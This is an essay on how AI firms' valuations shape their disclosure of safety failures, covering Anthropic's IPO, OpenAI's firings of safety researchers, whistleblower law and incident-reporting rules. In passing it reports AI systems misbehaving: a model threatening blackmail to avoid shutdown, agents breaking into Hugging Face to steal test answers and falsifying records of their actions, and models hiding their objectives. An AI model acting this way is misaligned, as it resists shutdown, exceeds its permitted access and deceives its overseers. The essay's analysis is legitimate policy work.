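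*The Sellout* (Andjelic, 2026) treats Anthropic's promise to protect humanity as a brand asset that the listing could devalue. State of AI similarly argues that talk of extinction did Anthropic little harm for five years and helped it stand out from rivals. This talk also helped with hiring, since Coxon had joined the company earlier in 2026 for its safety reputation.

Some skeptics suspected that Coxon's resignation was a stunt to promote the offering. State of AI replies, convincingly, that banks preparing a huge share sale don't want the client's head of alignment science to announce that there is no plan, and that companies pay advisers to prevent that kind of news. Anthropic could still benefit from the resignation without having staged it, and Amodei may have strengthened his reputation for honesty by agreeing with Coxon.

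Other alarming material was aimed instead at policymakers, who can restrict what Anthropic sells. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude threatened to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team as saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to affect people who had never thought about the risk.

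Anthropic's concern for safety has already hurt it politically. The company warned investors that its views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about how the government could use the models, not about the company's warnings about risk, but both come from the same public stance.

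Some investors also saw the danger as a reason for caution. On October 16, Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, asked Anthropic to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets. 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) reports that he warned a catastrophic accident after the listing could sharply lower the share price. Anthropic went ahead with the offering.

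The offer price doesn't show whether the warnings helped. Bankers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Anthropic sold its shares at about $1.5 trillion, but slower revenue growth and a fall in technology shares could explain the difference. Prediction markets on Anthropic's value, which Mowshowitz mentions, are more promising evidence. They fell by about 4% on the company's third-quarter revenue, and researchers could check how they moved after Hubinger's post on September 9 and the filing on October 26.

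### Evidence of power and evidence of poor control

Alarming news can show that a model is powerful, that its developer can't control it, or both. The formula V = B + pS doesn't distinguish between these, because p covers everything that has to go right. We can split p into two parts:

V = B + acS

Here a is the probability that the promised capability arrives, and c is the probability that the company can control it well enough to sell it if it does arrive. A developer with a present business worth $600 billion and a further $4,000 billion at stake would have a price of $2,200 billion if a is 0.50 and c is 0.80. The probabilities below are invented to show how different news could affect that price.

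| News | a | c | Price (billions) | Change (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | $2,200 | – |
| Its models speed up research more than expected | 0.52 | 0.80 | $2,264 | +$64 |
| A model escapes a test with a brilliant new attack | 0.52 | 0.76 | $2,181 | −$19 |
| A model enters a stranger's system by guessing a weak password | 0.50 | 0.76 | $2,120 | −$80 |

The brilliant attack would raise the price if investors lost less confidence in the developer's control. With c at 0.78 instead of 0.76, the price would be about $2,222 billion. A company therefore gains most by publishing evidence of capability alone, and it loses by publishing a clumsy failure that shows no new capability. It can gain from mixed news if it persuades people that the failure was easy to fix. Anthropic's first account of its summer break-ins, which called them closer to an operational failure than to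 misalignment, is the kind of explanation that would protect c.

Anthropic published evidence of its AI's power, of poor control over it, and of both. Its November statement that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress was mainly evidence of power. Its disclosures that its research had once sped up without anyone noticing, and that models had become better at concealing their objectives, were evidence of both. The July break-ins, in which models guessed weak passwords, were almost purely evidence of poor control. The theory that risk disclosures are advertising can't explain why Anthropic volunteered information about the break-ins while preparing to sell shares.

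A general warning that AI could cause human extinction may do little to lower Anthropic's share price. If AI killed everyone, people who had bought shares in a supermarket would lose as much as people who had bought Anthropic's, so the warning gives investors little reason to choose another company. It also implies that the technology is extremely powerful, which may raise the price.

Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence affects Anthropic's prospects in particular. It lowers c for the future systems that most of Anthropic's price depends on, unless investors think its competitors are no closer to a plan. The S-1 passages that reporters quoted fit this incentive only loosely. They include the extinction warning but not Hubinger's admission. However, Anthropic also told investors that it may become worse at measuring alignment, which should lower c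 as well.

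## Can employees disclose what their company does not?

Coxon and Hubinger warned about AI systems that don't exist yet. An employee who reveals evidence of a particular failure, such as a crash report or an unpublished test, takes a different risk, because the company can treat the disclosure as a breach of confidentiality. Outsiders still depend on these disclosures. The Wall Street Journal's account of TuSimple's crash drew on an internal report and on more than a dozen former employees.

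A company whose staff are likely to talk also has less reason to hide anything. For the driverless-taxi company in the earlier example, disclosure was cheaper than silence if the chance of discovery was above 76%. Suppose that chance is 80% when its engineers feel free to speak and 50% when they are afraid to. If they feel free to speak, silence has an expected cost of $33.6 billion, slightly more than the $32 billion cost of disclosing. Frightening them would cut the expected cost of silence to $21 billion, which would be enough to make it the cheaper choice.

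### What an employee stands to lose

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which usually vest over several years. Suppose an engineer at the taxi company owns $2 million of vested shares. If she reveals a failure that cuts the share price by 3.2%, she loses $64,000, and she can't legally avoid the loss by selling before the news is public. If the news convinced investors that driverless taxis would never arrive, she would lose $1.6 million. An engineer with the same holding at the office-software company would lose $8,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second.

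For most failures, this loss is small compared with what the company can take from her. Dismissal ends her salary and usually costs her any unvested shares. If her contract also lets the company cancel her vested shares, she could lose the whole $2 million, about 31 times what the news would cost her. A rising valuation strengthens that threat even if her contract stays the same. OpenAI's valuation grew from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $852 billion in 2026, so $2 million of shares at the start would have become nearly $20 million, ignoring dilution.

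A high valuation can also make it easier for employees who have already sold some shares to speak out, since they can afford to lose their jobs. Owning shares doesn't keep everyone quiet, either. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for ways to slow automated AI development, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed. The employees signed even though a slowdown might have reduced the value of their shares. But they revealed no particular failure, and OpenAI could hardly have punished hundreds of people at once.

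### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Even if they kept it, OpenAI could exclude them from the sales that let staff turn shares into cash. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

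The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed. As in Dye's model, silence was hard to interpret, because outsiders who heard no complaints from former employees couldn't tell that some had agreed not to complain.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. The company dropped it within days and released most former employees from their promises. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That limits the harm, but people who had signed to protect their shares had still kept quiet.

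Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that staff still at OpenAI faced a "chilling effect" when they tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Those staff are there to protect the company's reputation with the public and politicians. This may also support its valuation, but companies whose valuations depend little on future capabilities have such staff too.

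In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticize them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. If that failed, they wanted staff to be able to go public without retaliation. They blamed "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", an explanation close to the hypothesis. But their complaint about broad confidentiality agreements covered the industry, including Google DeepMind, whose parent Alphabet depends much less on future AI capabilities than OpenAI does.

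The next month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's confidentiality terms. They said OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any right to a whistleblower reward. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede reports of possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

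The exit agreements are good evidence that a high valuation can help a company buy silence, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI wanted it. The promise covered all criticism, whether of unsafe models or bad management, while a company concerned only with its capability claims would have had reason to ask for a narrower promise.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Part of their work was on monitorability, the ability to detect a model's misbehavior, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. News of their dismissal broke on October 1, 2026, and a week later they published a letter to three of the company's safety oversight groups.

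The table combines the letter with what the three said on social media, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (The News International, 2026).

| Researcher | Why OpenAI dismissed them, by their account | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
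| Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang, who co-led a program on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She reported opening the email within minutes |

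OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. After they published the letter, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

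Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt were set to delete themselves. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

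Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak because many people use them routinely, but they make it harder for the researchers to show that they sent nothing confidential. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it thinks they shared, or what the further breach of trust was. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked the company to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

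### Confidentiality or valuation?

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Those interests could include its valuation, but also a release date or a technical lead. The letter doesn't mention investors or shares.

The timing is suggestive because OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public in June, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026), and a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to keep damaging information from investors. But it also has lawful reasons to enforce confidentiality more strictly, since a leak could break the rules on promoting an offering or help a competitor. Even a company with no interest in its share price would probably dismiss someone who gave away its model designs.

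Some trade secrets also reveal safety limitations. On September 1, the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers deny being the source and say the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. A competitor could use details of such a technique to catch up, while an investor or regulator could learn from them that OpenAI might be losing a way to check its models. A rule against sharing designs would keep the information from all of them, whatever OpenAI's motive.

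OpenAI's treatment of people who leak good news would be a useful comparison. If it dismisses staff as readily for revealing an impressive unreleased model as for leaking damaging information, confidentiality is the better explanation. If it punishes only damaging leaks, the valuation hypothesis becomes more plausible.

Events before the break-in give clearer evidence of commercial pressure. Two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That haste could have served OpenAI's valuation, but any company competing for customers would also want to release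 its products on time. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI didn't mention these warnings in its August reply to an earlier congressional letter about the incident.

### Figure AI and Tesla

Robert Gruendel's lawsuit connects safety and investors more directly. Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. In September 2025, investors valued the company at $39 billion, 15 times its valuation in early 2024, although it had very few robots in commercial use. Figure dismissed Gruendel that month, and he sued in federal court in California in November.

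Gruendel alleges that he warned Figure's chief executive and chief engineer that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says he presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, who later funded the company, and that Figure "gutted" the plan in the month the funding round closed. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court.

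If the allegations are true, they fit the hypothesis better than anything known about the OpenAI dismissals. Nearly all of Figure's valuation depended on what its robots would do later, and the company would have used a safety plan to win investors' money and then cut the plan back. But Figure could have changed the plan for engineering reasons. A plan also resembles a forecast, so investors suing for fraud would have to show that Figure didn't intend to follow the plan when presenting it, or made it misleading by leaving something out. Internal messages about the funding round would be much better evidence of motive than the timing.

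Lukasz Krupski, a service technician at Tesla in Norway, gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt about 100 gigabytes of internal files. The newspaper reported in May 2023 that the files contained more than 2,400 customer complaints about unintended acceleration and more than 1,500 about braking. Employees had instructions to pass some technical findings to customers only by word of mouth. Krupski later told the BBC that he didn't think Tesla's self-driving technology was ready for public roads.

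The files revealed far more than Tesla's redacted crash reports do, and they concerned self-driving, the capability that supports much of its share price. But they also contained personal data on tens of thousands of employees, so Tesla had a good reason to object to the leak regardless of what else was in it. Krupski says Tesla dismissed him after he complained about workplace safety, an issue that had little to do with self-driving. His case shows how much an insider can reveal, but not that Tesla punished him to protect its valuation.

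### What the law protects

Employees have the most legal protection when they report fraud against investors. The table compares two federal laws with California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| Law or bill | What the employee must reasonably believe | Whom they can tell | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | Someone has broken securities law | The SEC | 10–30% of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million |
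| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | A listed company has committed certain kinds of fraud or broken SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | None |
| SB 53 | A frontier developer poses a catastrophic danger or has broken SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | There is a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security, or a violation of law | The government or people inside the company | None |

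The SEC's rewards can exceed what an employee loses. Nikola agreed to pay a $125 million penalty over its false claims. If the SEC collected all of a penalty that size, a whistleblower could receive between $12.5 million and $37.5 million. Even the smaller award would have been at least six times the value of Kokotajlo's equity. People can also report anonymously through a lawyer, so the company may never learn whom to punish.

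Sarbanes-Oxley makes retaliation easier to prove. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that employees suing under the act don't have to show their employer intended to retaliate. They must show that their report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to prove it would have dismissed them anyway. Without such a rule, employees may have little chance of proving retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

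Anthropic's employees gained whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the company went public. OpenAI's employees don't have it yet, so federal securities law generally protects them only after they report to the SEC. A stock market listing may therefore make it safer to raise concerns inside a company, even if it also gives managers a share price to defend.

SB 53 covers danger to the public, but only if the danger involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The law also protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not protect an engineer on another team who noticed a model reaching the internet.

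Grassley's bill would protect reports of smaller dangers and stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep retaliation disputes private. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, but it had not become law when they wrote in August. In September, senators were negotiating a wider AI safety bill, prompted largely by Coxon's resignation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

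### Why fraud is safer to report than danger

Securities law forbids deceiving investors, and the SEC can fine a company that does so and pay part of the fine to the person who reported it. But much of the danger from AI doesn't involve breaking the law, so an employee who warns of it may have no violation to report and no agency that can act. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

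The employee would be in a stronger position if OpenAI had told investors that its tests were sealed off from the internet. The same fact would then be evidence of a false statement, which anyone could report to the SEC. If OpenAI had told investors nothing about its tests, the employee would probably have nothing to report. As in *Macquarie*, a company that says nothing about safety is better protected than one that makes claims about it.

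A valuation that depends on capability claims can help a whistleblower. The taxi company's failures are more likely to be material than the software company's, so an employee there who reports that managers lied about a failure has a better claim to protection. Such a valuation gives managers more reason to hide failures, but it also brings more of those failures within securities law. It doesn't help employees who report failures that endanger the public without affecting the company's prospects.

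None of these laws clearly protects an employee who goes to an outside evaluator such as METR. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, says that California law protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to private organizations or the press. He adds that it probably shouldn't cover private groups. A company would struggle to keep any secret if employees could choose which outsiders to tell. But evaluators depend on company staff being candid with them, and Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over conversations that his job required.

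A contract could settle some of this in advance by naming the evaluators, listing what employees may tell them, and barring the company from punishing anyone who stays within those terms. In a letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organizations. The day after they published it, the company said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

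## Would compulsory incident reporting remove the pressure?

A contract can protect staff who talk to outside evaluators, but only if the company agrees to sign it. A government can instead require companies to report failures, so that managers no longer choose whether to disclose them. The US has done this for automated vehicles since 2021.

### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride services, to report crashes involving automated driving. They had to report each crash within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Before the order, officials often had no way to count these crashes, as in Arizona before Uber's fatal crash in 2018.

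The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, injured or struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. For fully automated cars such as robotaxis, the company must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Most other robotaxi crashes go into monthly reports. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

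NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to operate, and the narrative. Tesla has redacted all three. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies are supposed to keep such claims narrow, but a properly filed claim keeps the information hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on it.

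Outsiders have still learned a lot from the reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 9,100 crashes a year, and says the driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. Journalists use them too. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) described three deaths that an investigation had traced through the redacted filings. Cruise didn't have to tell the press that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but because of the order, leaving this out of its crash reports led to $2 million in federal penalties.

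The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged, asked the White House budget office to approve it for three more years, and said it planned to turn it into a regulation. It rejected requests to add near misses, fleet mileage and independent checks of the reports, largely because of the extra work for companies. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order takes the average company about 175 hours a year.

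### Crashes the company doesn't know about

A company that learns little about crashes involving its cars has little to report. Consumer Reports (2026) gives the example of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford monitored how the system performed but hadn't designed the monitoring to send crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

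Ford's share price depends little on self-driving, so this case isn't evidence of pressure from investors. But it shows how a reporting duty can reward companies for knowing less about their crashes. NHTSA warns that a company with better crash detection may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Consumer Reports wants companies that can detect crashes remotely to be required to look for them. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice, which covers news of a crash from any source, including complaints, press reports and lawsuits.

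Companies also report late. In August 2025, NHTSA was investigating why Tesla had reported some crashes "several months or more" after they happened, when the deadline was one or five days, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. A technical fault could explain the delay, but the penalty for reporting late is little deterrent to a company of Tesla's size. At the order's daily rate, reporting one crash 100 days late would cost at most $2.8 million.

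### Three state laws and the Hugging Face break-in

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an incident qualifies in any of these cases:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
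- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's duties for large developers begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

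The break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through the clause's conditions in July and concluded that it was far from clear that the law covered the incident. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions to steal answers to a test, but it wasn't yet clear whether they had tried to hide this. The behavior arguably fell outside what the test was designed to provoke, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and apparently hadn't expected an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the financial harm was limited and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions.

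Outside investigators who visited OpenAI later found that the agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception. But the investigators needed extensive access to OpenAI's offices and transcripts to learn this. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need the results of an investigation to know whether it must report, even though reporting is meant to produce that information. Anthropic's break-ins that summer fit the definition even less well, because the company found no evidence that its models had tried to evade oversight.

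Even if SB 53 had clearly applied, it might not have produced much more disclosure. The California law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and OpenAI acknowledged its role about a day after making the connection. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's brief first announcement included much of this.

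California's reports also go to officials, not the public. According to CalMatters (2025), the state will publish an anonymized annual summary from 2027, so readers won't know which models were involved. A developer could therefore report an embarrassing failure without its investors finding out.

Another provision of SB 53 may do more for public disclosure. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Officials can enforce this even if no investor lost money. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

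Illinois also requires large developers to hire outside auditors. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors might notice incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report.

### Europe's reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They normally have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, or less if someone died. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

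Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither duty requires the developer to tell the public. But the Act lets the EU share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so US officials might learn about an American developer's failure from the EU.

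| Rule | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | NHTSA | Each report, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymized annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
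| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | Redacted audits |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Up to 15 days | National authorities | Nothing by right |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

### Reporting to investors

Under most of these rules, officials learn of incidents first and the public later, if at all. Strauss and colleagues want companies to inform investors. Since 2023, an SEC rule has required listed companies to report a material cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. They propose a similar item for AI incidents that meaningfully affect a company's operations, customers, compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends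 on. They would also require companies to explain each year how they test and monitor their AI. As with other filings, the SEC could act against companies that failed to report or misled investors.

The proposal wouldn't apply to OpenAI while it is private. Strauss and colleagues therefore also propose making it harder for large companies to avoid public reporting. US rules let a company have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before it must register with the SEC, and an investment vehicle with many members counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each member separately and cap the total a company could raise privately, perhaps at $1 billion.

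To show that companies disclose too little, researchers collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model classified about 67% of those with enough text as positive and 18% as negative. The filings rarely mentioned safety. The researchers didn't compare these filings with filings on other subjects, so the figures don't show that companies are more reluctant to report bad news about AI than bad news in general.

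A rule based on materiality would apply most often to companies whose valuations depend on capability claims, because the same failure would cost them more. But managers would decide whether a failure was material, and they could persuade themselves that one bad test wasn't material. The rule also wouldn't cover a danger to the public that had no effect on the business.

Double materiality would close that last gap by requiring companies to report harm to other people as well as risks to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues favor it because the filings they studied almost never covered harms to society. European sustainability standards already use the principle, but none of their 10 topics is specifically about AI. Opponents argue that serious harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so reporting to investors is enough. That may be true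 of a fatal crash, but disinformation can harm millions of people without giving any of them a strong claim against the company.

Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest that public authorities could make such harms financially material by fining companies for them. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. A company expecting a fine of that size would have to consider warning its investors. But if reporting an incident led to a fine, the company would also have more reason to hide it.

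### Do disclosure rules make anyone safer?

Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence from US mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine operators that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines before and after the change. Relative to the other mines, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. Labor productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines changed how they worked.

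The government already published the safety records on a website, so the improvement came from putting them in front of investors. Mines report their own injuries, and some may have started reporting fewer, but citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount. The timing is a bigger concern. In April 2010, an explosion at a mine owned by a listed company killed 29 people. The disaster helped bring about the law and may also have made other listed owners more careful, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

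The study is good evidence that managers respond when investors see a safety record, but weaker evidence that they would report failures nobody else had recorded. Inspectors regularly visit mines and write down what they find. Frontier AI developers mostly keep their own records, so an AI rule would have to get the information from them as well as publicize it.

The evidence from the SEC's cyber rule is less precise. Strauss and colleagues think it "seems to have worked", because companies now report attacks faster and in a more comparable form, but they didn't measure the change. In the rule's first months, some companies used the new item to report attacks they considered immaterial or hadn't finished assessing. In May 2024, an SEC official asked them to report such attacks under a voluntary item instead. These companies reported more than the rule required, but outsiders can't count the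 attacks that other companies decided were immaterial and never mentioned.

Strauss and colleagues also credit enforcement. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay the SEC a combined $7 million over misleading statements about earlier cyberattacks. The SEC said one of them, Unisys, had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew hackers had broken into its systems.

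### Could a rule lead to less testing?

A duty to publish test results could discourage testing. In the earlier model, in which companies are worth between 0 and 1 and half of them have a result, investors value a silent company at 0.41 because they suspect it of hiding a bad result. If every company with a result had to publish it, investors would know that a silent company had none, and would value it at the average, 0.5. A company whose engineers expected a result of 0.3 would then do better by not testing. Investors might eventually become suspicious of companies that don't test, but only if they could tell which companies had a reason to test.

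Arnold and Llerena also warn that a law gives developers an incentive to skip risk assessments or do them badly if it requires a report only after an assessment and sets no minimum standard for the assessment. They propose minimum requirements, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymize their reports so that the companies that look hardest for problems don't suffer for it. They also favor reporting on a regular schedule over reporting at a model's release, when developers are in a hurry.

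Companies can respond to any of these rules with empty wording, as their warnings about cyberattacks showed. They have less room for generalities when reporting a particular event, but the rules can still require little detail. Illinois requires the same kind of short statement as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Detailed reports can also help attackers. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries. They distinguish safety hazards, which other companies need to hear about, from security weaknesses, which can be dangerous to publicize. A regulator could receive the full details of a weakness immediately and publish them after the company had fixed it. The SEC's cyber rule already lets companies leave out technical details if disclosing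 them would hamper their response to an attack.

Wei and Heim also found that few systems combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because people report less if they expect a fine. US aviation separates the two by letting pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which can promise them anonymity and doesn't regulate airlines. AI engineers could report near misses to a similar body, while their employers reported serious incidents to a regulator. NHTSA's crash order doesn't cover near misses, so a robotaxi company doesn't have to report a car that narrowly avoids a cyclist.

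### Which part of the calculation would change?

In the earlier model, a company does better by concealing an incident than by disclosing it if L(1 − d) > dF, where L is the loss from disclosing, d the chance of discovery and F the penalty for concealment. Reporting rules can change all three.

| Measure | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for missing or false reports | F | Rises |
| Outside audits, or records that outsiders can compare with a company's reports | d | Rises |
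| Reports that only officials can read | L | Falls, because investors don't see the news |
| The same duty for all competitors | L | Probably falls, because no company is alone in reporting failures |
| Fines for the incident itself | L | Rises if reporting triggers the fine |

The existing fines are too small to change the driverless-taxi company's decision. With the earlier figures, including an even chance of discovery, silence avoids an expected loss of $16 billion and carries an expected penalty of $5 billion. The crash order's maximum fine would raise the expected penalty by about $70 million, and California's by $500,000. If the company had annual revenue of $40 billion, a fine of 3% would raise the expected penalty by $600 million. Fines alone would make disclosure cheaper than silence only if F exceeded $32 billion. Raising the chance of discovery above 76% would also make disclosure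 cheaper, without any increase in fines, so Illinois's audits may matter more than its deadline.

Requiring every competitor to report would help if investors punish companies for standing out. The Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* argues that a company that discloses a problem risks a lower valuation, while competitors that stay silent avoid this. If all robotaxi companies had to report similar failures, investors might treat one company's report as normal. If the chance of discovery stayed the same, L would have to fall from $32 billion to less than $10 billion for disclosure to cost less than silence. It might not fall that far, because many reports could convince investors that driverless taxis were further off than they had thought.

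Confidential reporting could reduce L much more, since officials would hear about the failure but investors wouldn't. A company might then report readily unless it feared losing a permit. But its share price would still depend on investors not knowing about the failure, so the company would have as much reason as before to leave it out of public statements.

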